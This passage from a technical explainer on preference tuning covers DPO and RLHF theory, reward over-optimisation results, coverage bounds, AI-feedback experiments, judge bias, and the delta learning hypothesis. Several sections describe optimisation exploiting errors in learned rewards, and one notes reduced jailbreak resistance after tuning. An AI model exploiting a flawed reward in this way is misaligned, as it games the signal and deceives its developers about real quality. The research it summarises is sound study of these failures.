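In the first row of the table, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise the excellent answer's probability above 0.999. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.03 to 0.1. With $\beta$ this low, the SFT model would hardly limit the result in this example if the rewards were exact and samples unlimited.

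Learned rewards contain errors, however, and a small $\beta$ magnifies their effect. We can extend the example with a fourth answer that is confident but wrong. It has a true reward of 0, a learned reward of 4, and a probability of 0.001 taken from the poor answer. The average squared error on the reference model's answers is only 0.016, because the model rarely gives this one. With $\beta=1$, tuning raises the average true reward from 0.30 to 0.55. With $\beta=0.5$, the wrong answer makes up 47% of the output, and the average true reward is slightly lower, at 0.54. With $\beta=0.25$, the wrong answer makes up 98% of the output, and the average true reward falls to 0.06, well below the starting point.

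Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, called reward over-optimisation, in a setting modelled on InstructGPT. Because human labels were expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised an SFT model against those smaller models by two methods, RL and best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

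As the KL divergence grew, the true score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the curve was $d(a-b\log d)$ for RL and $d(a-bd)$ for best-of-N. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and falls below the starting score beyond $d=a/b$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The explicit KL penalty did not measurably raise the true score at any given distance from the SFT model. It worked like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

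Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve for RL also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates as the true score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit to the KL divergence.

More preference data makes a larger move safe, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the gain over the starting model's average reward is at most

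$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that the answers' rewards are independent and normally distributed. Under this bound, $K$ is worth raising only in step with the logarithm of $M$, so each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. In the worked example, the weaker SFT model needs 3.9 more nats than the better one to reach the excellent answer every time, which by this rule would take about 50 times as much preference data.

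Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest learned reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the best true reward closely ($R^2=0.992$), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2=0.990$). Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support its exact form. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model without training it.

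### What coverage theory guarantees

In the four-answer example, a learned reward with a tiny average error was badly wrong about one rare answer. Coverage theory provides guarantees about this risk by comparing the probabilities the starting model gives to answers with those a better model would give.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with InstructGPT-style RL when both learn from the same fixed set of pairs. DPO is offline and never samples new answers, while the RL is online and samples from the current model throughout training. The analysis assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, bounded true rewards, pairs sampled from the reference model, and a learned reward whose average squared error on the reference model's answers is at most $\varepsilon$. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the model's own probabilities.

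For DPO, the shortfall from the optimum is at most of order $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the largest factor by which any model could raise the probability of any answer. In the three-answer example, it is $1/0.001=1000$ for the first SFT model and $1/0.05=20$ for the second. For online RL, the constant only has to hold for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so it is never larger and can be much smaller. The online RL result also assumes that the reward model's outputs are bounded, which developers can ensure by clipping them.

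The difference arises because the DPO loss includes only answers in the dataset. Song and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, the third of which the reference model never gives. DPO can assign slightly too little probability to the first two and put the remainder on the third. This barely changes the loss but makes the KL divergence infinite. Online RL would sample the third answer and apply the KL penalty to it.

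To test this explanation, Song and colleagues added fresh, unlabelled samples to DPO and used them only to compute the KL penalty. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. Since the samples added no preference labels, the improvement came from enforcing the penalty. The method still had a lower win rate than full online RL.

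For real language models, the constants in these bounds can be enormous. A 500-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about $10^{-23}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is too large for the DPO bound to be informative. The bounds are more useful for showing which changes should help, such as better SFT data or fresh samples, than for predicting a score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much one can gain by sampling from a fixed model and choosing with an imperfect reward. They measure coverage by

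$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star}\!\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi^\star$ is now any good model chosen for comparison. If it always gives the excellent answer, $C$ is again 1000 or 20. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there is a worst case in which the result falls short of $\pi^\star$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on the starting model's answers. With an error of 0.016, as in the four-answer example, that is 1.0 point for the first SFT model and 0.14 for the second. Unlimited sampling cannot remove this loss. A more accurate reward can.

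Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall for best-of-N is at most about $C/N+\sqrt{N\varepsilon}$. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows because more samples make a good answer more likely. The second term grows because more samples also include more answers that the reward model scores too highly. On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased. Huang and colleagues also designed a selection rule that penalizes rare answers more strongly. It matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and its guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows.

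In both of these analyses, the starting model's coverage is fixed. On-policy training changes it, because each round samples from an improved model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compared offline DPO with a version that samples and labels a new batch of pairs in every round. To get within a distance $\epsilon$ of the optimal model's parameters, offline learning needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about

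$$\max\!\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\Big\},$$

where $R$ limits how far the optimal parameters can be from the starting ones. With $C=1000$, $R=4$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and with constants left out, this comes to about 3,700 pairs against 100,000.

The proof assumes a simple linear model, an exact Bradley–Terry judge and an optimal model within the class being trained. It also needs each batch to contain at least on the order of $C$ pairs, so a weak starting model still requires a large first batch. The reference model stays fixed throughout, so on-policy sampling reaches $\pi^*$ faster but does not change it.

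These results assume that enough comparisons will reveal the reward. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that this assumption can fail even with unlimited, noiseless, online comparisons, because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose a model cannot tell in advance which of three problems is hard and must use one strategy for all of them. A quick strategy scores 1, 1 and 0, and a careful one scores 0.9, 0.9 and 1. The quick strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful one has the higher total. Zhao and colleagues treat training as a choice among strategies learned in pretraining, and prove that relying on comparisons can reduce the reward by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Better SFT data would not remove this limit, because the limit comes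 from the format of the preference labels.

### Where the limit gives way

The closed-form solution rules out only answers to which the starting model gives a probability of exactly zero, and language models give almost every answer some probability. How far tuning can raise the probability of other answers depends on $\beta$, the reward and sampling, all of which developers can change.

In a neural network, prompts and answers share parameters, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that DPO leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if it never appears in the comparisons. That, however, roughly describes a model in which each answer has its own parameter.

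Song and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulation with 100 answers, each described by 16 features. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 answers, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online RL raised the probability of the best answer, while the probability of the chosen answers in the data fell. When the team removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen answers, but the training data no longer indicated which of those were good. Generalisation can therefore compensate for a gap in coverage if the features that make an answer good also appear in the training pairs. Theories of learning from pairs of weak answers depend on the same effect.

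Repeated rounds weaken the limit further if developers replace the reference model each time. After $k$ rounds with the same reward, the solution is

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

which is what a single round would give with $\beta$ divided by $k$. In the worked example with $\beta=1$, the excellent answer goes from 0.001 to 0.013, 0.12, 0.55 and 0.91 over four rounds. Kim and colleagues regard this compounding as a flaw, because the model eventually gives only the highest-reward answer, and they recommend keeping the original reference model. Compounding also magnifies any error in the reward, just as a lower $\beta$ would. Fresh labels on the current model's answers can correct such errors, provided the judge can recognise them. That condition is harder to meet when the reward comes from the starting model itself.

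Answer pairs written by other models avoid the sampling problem. The reference probability still affects the solution, but at the usual small values of $\beta$ it is often a smaller obstacle than sampling. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, the gain from DPO depended heavily on the quality of the chosen answers. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model on answers from a mix of other models, ranked by a reward model. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 12.7% before DPO. When the rejected answer was always the worst available, the win rate rose to 25.8% with low-quality chosen answers and to 36.5% with the best available.

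In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, adding on-policy answers helped more when the chosen answers were already good, and it did not make up for weak ones. The researchers replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected answers came from the model being trained. With high-quality chosen answers, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With low-quality ones, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Doubling the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

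## When the judge is stronger than the teacher

A developer can use a strong model to write SFT answers or to compare a student's answers for preference tuning. For many open chat models of 2023, GPT-3.5 wrote much of the SFT data and the stronger GPT-4 supplied the preference labels. These models improved a good deal during preference tuning, either because the comparisons taught them something that imitation could not or just because the labels came from a stronger model.

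In February 2024, Sharma and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by using GPT-4 as the teacher too. SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the two-stage process. They concluded that the gains from AI feedback came "virtually entirely" from pairing a weak teacher with a stronger judge.

### The experiment

The team used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that already contained GPT-3.5's answers. They collected new answers to the same prompts from early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The base models included Llama 7B, Mistral 7B, the larger Mixtral, and models from the Yi and DeepSeek families.

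To train a model with feedback, they first ran SFT on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. They chose this share because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first tenth of the data and barely improved with the rest. For each remaining prompt, they paired one answer from the teacher with one from the newly trained student, and asked the judge which was better. The more common method of pairing two samples from the student gave worse results. They then ran DPO on the labelled pairs, with $\beta=0.05$. The models trained by SFT alone learned from answers to all the prompts.

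AlpacaEval supplied the test. The model that had labelled the training pairs also scored the results, using the same prompt template.

### What feedback added

When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most base models, but Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. However, SFT on the judge's own answers matched or beat this result for every base model.

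The conference version of the paper gives the most detail for Mistral 7B. It also includes a test of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT.

| Training of Mistral 7B | Win rate compared with SFT on GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, then PPO with GPT-4's labels | at most +3.4 points |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, then DPO with GPT-4's labels | +14.4 points |
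| SFT on GPT-4's answers | about +20 points |

The DPO model won 71.1% of its comparisons, so the starting model must have won near 57%, and the model trained on GPT-4's answers in the high seventies. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so random variation in the test instructions probably does not explain the lead over the DPO model. The standard error does not cover variation between training runs.

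The PPO result is weaker evidence because Sharma and colleagues tried only five settings and suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) supports that suspicion. It found that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains.

In another experiment, GPT-4 was both teacher and judge. The student learned first from GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts, and then from GPT-4's choices between its own answers and the student's. This gave little or no improvement over SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. In the same experiment with Claude and Llama 7B, the student trained with feedback did worse than the one trained by SFT alone.

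One reason imitation did so well on a test of the judge's preferences may be that the labels carry little information. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so GPT-4's verdicts on about 41,000 pairs contain at most about five kilobytes. A single written answer can run to hundreds of tokens and shows the student which facts to include, in what order and at what length. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, the student was trained on no GPT-4 answers.

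### Swapping the preference data

Llama 7B might have gained little from feedback because its own samples were too poor to learn from, or because the base model could not make much use of feedback. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on each other's preference data. The win rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Base model | Trained on pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Trained on pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
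|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by only 2.6 points, roughly the standard error of the difference. The two base models were 23.5 points apart on either dataset. Better samples evidently did little for Llama 7B. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the representations formed in pretraining limit how much a model can gain from comparisons.

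That reading is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the table. The 23.5 points include whatever lead Mistral already had after SFT, so they do not measure how well each model responds to feedback. The two datasets were also more alike than the column headings suggest, because each pair contained an answer from GPT-3.5 and the swap changed only the other answer.

### Why imitation wins in the toy problem

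The team's other explanation is a shortage of good samples. They illustrated this with the toy problem described earlier, where the student's answers centre on the 40th percentile of quality and the teacher's on the 80th. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the student's 500,000 labelled pairs, then computed the tuned model from the closed-form solution with $\beta=0.1$. Since this step is exact, poor optimisation cannot explain why the feedback model did worse.

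A simplified version shows how far feedback can move the student. Suppose its answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ percentile points, and the reward rises by $g$ for each point. Multiplying that curve by $\exp(r/\beta)$ keeps its width the same and moves its centre by

$$\Delta=\frac{s^2 g}{\beta}.$$

With $s=10$, $g=0.025$ and $\beta=0.1$, the centre moves up 25 points, from the 40th percentile to the 65th, while imitation moves it to the 80th. Halving the spread of the student's responses would cut the 25-point improvement to about six points.

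Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would move the centre to the 90th percentile, well past the teacher. But of the million student answers in the 500,000 pairs, only about 30 would rank above the 80th percentile and probably none above the 90th. Sharma and colleagues do not lower $\beta$ because the learned reward would then have to be accurate on kinds of answers that were almost absent from its training data.

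They also note that imitation gave more varied answers than feedback did. This matters more for average reward than for win rate, because one terrible answer can drag down an average but counts as only one loss in a win rate.

The toy problem fits some of the experiments better than others. With GPT-3.5 as teacher, the pairs lacked answers as good as GPT-4's. With GPT-4 as teacher, every pair contained one, so a shortage of good answers cannot explain why feedback added so little. GPT-4 probably ranked its own answer higher in most of those pairs, in which case its labels mostly duplicated the training signal from SFT on the same answers. If a shortage of good answers were the limit, Llama 7B should also have gained more from the stronger model's samples in the data swap.

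### One model as teacher, judge and evaluator

An evaluation favors preference tuning when the evaluator is also the training judge, and imitation when the evaluator is the teacher, because a student picks up habits of style and format that its teacher may rate highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this second bias in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

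Their score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with its average win rate from both judges. If the teacher gives its student 62% and the other judge gives it 38%, the average is 50%, and the score is 24% because 62 is 24% higher than 50. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. When the team trained students on human-written answers and then ran DPO on preferences labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini, the score was only 5.2%.

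If GPT-4 behaved the same way in the earlier experiments, it would have favoured students trained on its answers much more than students trained on its labels. With Mistral 7B, a bias of this size could account for the whole lead of about six points that SFT on GPT-4's answers had over DPO. The bias is hard to correct for because it varies between pairs of models. Li, Sun and colleagues found almost none between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two student models. In a later check on the GPT-4o and Gemini students, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

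Repeating the experiment with Claude did not remove the problem, because Claude then served as teacher, judge and evaluator. Having Claude or people score the models trained with GPT-4 would have been a better check. Response length may also have affected the scores. The team's instructions for reproducing the results, as listed on Ecosyste.ms, specify the original AlpacaEval, which does not correct for length.

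This bias is less likely to affect the finding that feedback adds little after SFT on GPT-4's answers, since both models in that comparison were trained on GPT-4's answers. It is more likely to affect the claim that SFT on GPT-4's answers beats SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by feedback.

### Why human feedback may be different

Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback and instruction following. They point out that human feedback has repeatedly improved models after SFT on human-written answers, which they attribute to contractors preferring better answers than they write. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar argument. A person can therefore be a better judge than teacher, and the same mismatch made AI feedback useful.

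In a language model, the gap between judging answers and writing them may be smaller, or even reversed. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were often better at writing answers than at telling good ones from bad. Human and AI labels may also contain different kinds of errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as consistent but high in bias. Adding more labels averages out noise but reinforces bias.

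Sharma and colleagues argued for SFT partly on cost. They said that comparing two answers might cost more than writing one, because the model has to read both. The prices that Raghavendra and colleagues later paid for GPT-4o suggest that comparing costs less. The conference version of Sharma and colleagues' paper also mentions that AI feedback could teach safe behaviour cheaply and automatically, but its experiments did not test this.

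### Evidence from newer models

The teacher, judge and student models in these experiments are several generations old. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full design with current models, although the 2025 survey on GRAPE still presents the conclusion as valid. Several newer experiments test parts of it.

The mathematics experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues is the closest case. GPT-4o wrote the SFT solutions, and the team kept those with correct final answers. GPT-4o also scored solutions from a lightly trained Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from 1 to 5. Although the teacher and judge were the same model, SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone at larger budgets. The test was accuracy on GSM8K, so a judge's bias towards its own student could not have affected the result. But even the best split between SFT and preference data brought only modest gains in mathematics. GPT-4o also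 saw a reference answer when it scored each solution, which made it a better judge than it would have been unaided.

*Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) isolates the value of having a rejected answer. It trains models to reconstruct a teacher's reasoning from the teacher's final response. One model learned by SFT on genuine reasoning from several teachers. Another learned by DPO, with the same reasoning as the chosen examples and synthetic reasoning as the rejected ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the DPO model's reconstructions to be better, and the advantage was largest on a family of teachers left out of preference training. Models can therefore learn things from contrast that they don't learn by imitating the same good examples. However, the task is narrow, and the labels came from knowing which reasoning was genuine, so the result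 is weak evidence about a judge's verdicts.

In *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025), DPO lowered the scores of two out of three 7-billion-parameter models after SFT on reasoning from a strong teacher. This fits the idea that good SFT data leaves little for preference tuning to add. But the preference pairs contrasted answers to a question with answers to its reversed form, and no judge was involved, so the drop may instead reflect poor preference data.

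Strong models can also give feedback in words. *MulFeRL* (2026) compared two ways of spending roughly the same amount on GPT-4o. Student models either imitated its answers or used its comments to revise their own failed solutions, with RL reinforcing the revisions that passed a check. Feedback worked better than imitation with both base models, on mathematics and on other reasoning tasks. This is the opposite of the 2024 result, but the comments contained far more information than a preference label, and the check added information that did not come from GPT-4o.

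### How strong must the judge be?

The 2024 experiments compare the judge with the teacher. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge need not be stronger than the student either. Feedback improved on SFT even when the judge was the same size as the student, or was the same checkpoint the student started from. Google DeepMind's slides on the work list PaLM 2 XS as both judge and student. These results do not contradict Sharma and colleagues, because a judge no better than the student may still be better than whoever wrote the SFT answers.

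A judge weaker than the student can sometimes also help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of problems from two AIME competitions on its first attempt wrote critiques for one that solved 72%, and the stronger model did better with the critiques. Their quality still mattered, because in one test the worst critiques left the stronger model slightly below its unaided result when it had 16 attempts.

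*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) found a limit to this. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave each other feedback, without preference tuning. On easier mathematics, GPT-5 mini reached 94.4% with GPT-5's feedback, compared with 93.0% when it learned only whether its answers were correct. GPT-5 also helped GPT-5 mini on the harder OmniMath benchmark. But GPT-5 mini solved only 62.5% of those problems unaided, and its feedback was too unreliable to improve GPT-5. A judge's skill at the task seems to matter more than whether it is stronger than the student.

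### A cap, or more room to improve

Weak SFT data could limit the final model, or it could just leave preference tuning with more to fix. In both cases, feedback should produce a large gain after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and a small one after SFT on GPT-4's. But enough feedback should bring both models to the same level if weak data only leaves more to fix. If weak data limits the final model, the model trained on GPT-3.5's answers should stay behind however good the feedback is.

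The results for Mistral 7B lie in between. Before DPO, the model trained with SFT on GPT-4's answers scored about 20 points higher than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, and DPO narrowed the gap by about 14 points. Most of the initial gap was therefore room for DPO to improve the model. The remaining six points could be a limit imposed by the weaker SFT data, but they could also reflect the evaluator's bias or too little preference data.

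They could also come from the pairs. When Sharma and colleagues changed the teacher, they changed both the SFT answers and the teacher's half of each preference pair. In the earlier notation for a final score, they compared $F(S_1,P_1)$ with $F(S_2,P_2)$, but a test for a cap has to vary $S$ alone. The missing experiment would run SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, then DPO on pairs that include GPT-4's answers. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this could make up much of the difference in final score, since improving the preferred answers in the pairs raised the win rate of a single SFT model by more than 10 points. The gain would still come from GPT-4's writing, but through the pairs instead of the SFT set.

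The base model may also impose a limit. If a 7-billion-parameter model can reach only a certain win rate, SFT on excellent answers might by itself bring the model close to that rate. Feedback would then add little, and better SFT data would not help either. Llama 7B's poor results suggest this, and larger or newer base models might have gained more from the same feedback.

Sharma and colleagues advise trying SFT on a strong model's answers before building a feedback pipeline. That advice depends on having a teacher much stronger than the student. Developers of the strongest models have no such teacher, and imitating the best available answers can make their models worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found this effect on a smaller scale. SFT on answers from a 4-billion-parameter model made two 8-billion-parameter models worse, while preference tuning on pairs containing the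 same answers improved them.

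## Preference pairs that improve a model beyond the answers they contain

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why answers that harm a model under SFT can still improve it under preference tuning. They propose that the model learns from the "delta", the quality gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. A gap between two weak answers could then improve a model that already writes better than both, so weak answers should limit preference tuning much less than they limit SFT. When GPT-4 judged answers for models trained on GPT-3.5's answers, the judge was stronger than the teacher. Geng and colleagues tried to avoid using a strong model as either judge or teacher.

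### The two conditions

Write $\mu(x,y)$ for how good answer $y$ is as a reply to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developer wants to improve. Let $M$ be the model in training, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, with $\mu(x,y_w)>\mu(x,y_l)$. The hypothesis is that natural pairs exist which meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what $M$ can already produce, so SFT on it makes $M$ worse or at best does not help.
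2. Preference tuning on the pair raises $M$'s performance above $\mu(x,y_w)$.

Since $M$ starts at or above the level of the chosen answer, any real improvement meets the second condition. The hypothesis does not specify how common such pairs are, and some pairs with a clear gap did harm.

### Tests with a known gap

In their simplest test, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count, as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. The team trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings, using either SFT or DPO.

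| Training | Headings in the training answers | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with two or three headings made the model use fewer headings, while DPO on pairs of the same answers made it use far more than those answers contained. Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs whose answers had the same number of headings had almost none. One answer from the DPO-tuned model had 81 headings, with nearly every word turned into a heading, which is hardly an improvement. This happened because the pairs indicated a direction of change but no limit. The lack of a limit does no harm for a quality such as correctness, but it can for length or formatting.

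The pilot experiment that prompted the hypothesis used ordinary answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with answers from many models. Geng and colleagues removed every answer by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena. SFT on the remaining chosen answers cut the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, and its AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to 8.9. DPO on pairs with the same chosen answers instead raised the average to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model's average went from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and to 59.0 with DPO.

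In a third test, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers itself, so none was better than what it could already produce. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the model's own answers lowered its score by 1.2 points, DPO raised it by 0.4, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it by 0.7. Nobody checked individual pairs, so in some of them the smaller model's answer was probably better.

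Gains of 0.4 and 0.6 points, reported without error bars, could be noise. The contrasts between DPO and SFT are more convincing, since the UltraFeedback answers that produced a small gain under DPO lowered the same model's score by 7.8 points under SFT.

### Replacing GPT-4o in the Tülu 3 recipe

Gains were much larger for a student that had been through SFT but not yet preference tuning. The original Tülu 3 recipe collected answers to about 271,000 prompts, many from models with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the answers at a cost of roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They always treated the larger model's answer as the better one, so they needed no judge.

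| Benchmark | Student before DPO | Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected) | Student after DPO on these pairs | Student after DPO on Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 44.2 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 7.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
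| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 90.5 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 |

The cheap preference pairs improved the model as much as the expensive ones. AlpacaEval accounted for about a third of the total gain, but without it both datasets still raised the average by a little over four points.

Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers, and whether they were weak depends on the benchmark. Qwen and the student had almost the same average, but Qwen scored twice as high on MATH, so the student's gain there may be ordinary transfer from a model that is better at mathematics. IFEval is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because Qwen scored seven points below the student and the student still gained seven. On AlpacaEval, the tuned student scored twice as high as Qwen.

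Two datasets with weaker answers give a cleaner test. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averages 11.4 points less than the student, yet training on pairs that ranked its answers above the 0.5B model's raised the student's average to 59.3. On GSM8K, where the 1.5B model scored 66.2, the student improved from 76.0 to 79.8. Pairs that ranked Llama 3.2 3B's answers above Llama 3.2 1B's raised the student's average to 61.1 and its GSM8K score to 81.5, although the 3B model scored only 75.7 on GSM8K.

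The result did not depend on labelling by model size. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels for the best dataset, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9. Training with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, gave 62.4. With the smaller OLMo-2-7B-SFT as the student, the Qwen pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's own judge-labelled dataset gave 54.8.

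Geng and colleagues read a sample of the pairs and found that the 3B model was sometimes right where the 1.5B model was wrong. It also sometimes gave more detail, or worked through the steps where the smaller model gave only an answer. A strong student may already be able to do all of this, but not consistently. If so, the pairs could make its existing habits more reliable without teaching it anything new.

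The student's average over six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 with the Qwen 3B pairs and to 87.3 with the original Tülu 3 data. Nearly all of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the preferred answers came from the less resistant model. This can explain only part of the loss, because the Llama pairs also lowered the student's resistance, from 90.1 to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. The team suspects that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all of these datasets share, contributed to the loss.

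### How large the gap has to be

To vary the gap, Geng and colleagues formed all 21 pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and trained the Tülu student on each dataset. GPT-4o graded 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. In this test of one student and one set of prompts, final performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data and the Qwen 3B pairs both have average gaps above that point, which would explain why they work equally well even though GPT-4o rated their chosen answers 4.44 and 3.98 respectively.

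The quality of the chosen answers still had some effect. Those from the 1.5B model helped less than expected from the size of their gap, perhaps because that model was much weaker than the student. But once the chosen answers were as good as the student's own, better ones added little.

SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger that model was. But SFT on the 72B model's answers still improved the student less than DPO on pairs whose chosen answers came from the 3B model. The comparison somewhat favours DPO, because the team used the best available rejected answers for each set of chosen ones. The student had also already learned from strong answers in its original SFT, so it may have had little left to learn by imitation.

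DPO on two datasets made the student worse. In these datasets, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers from the 32B or the 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training, which the DPO loss allows. Geng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that when both answers are much better than the student's own, lowering their probabilities suppresses good behaviour.

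### Why two weak teachers can point in the right direction

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that sorts points into two classes. The student, the two teachers and the correct rule are each a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct direction. For every data point, training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. These effects cancel when the teachers agree, so the student learns only from the points where they disagree, which move it towards the better teacher.

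On average, the student therefore moves along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The better teacher lies closer to the correct direction, so the difference points partly that way, however poor both teachers are. The errors of the teachers also push the student sideways, and this matters if it reinforces the student's own mistakes. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_l$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the correct direction. A small step helps if

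$$(\alpha_w-\alpha_l)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,E,$$

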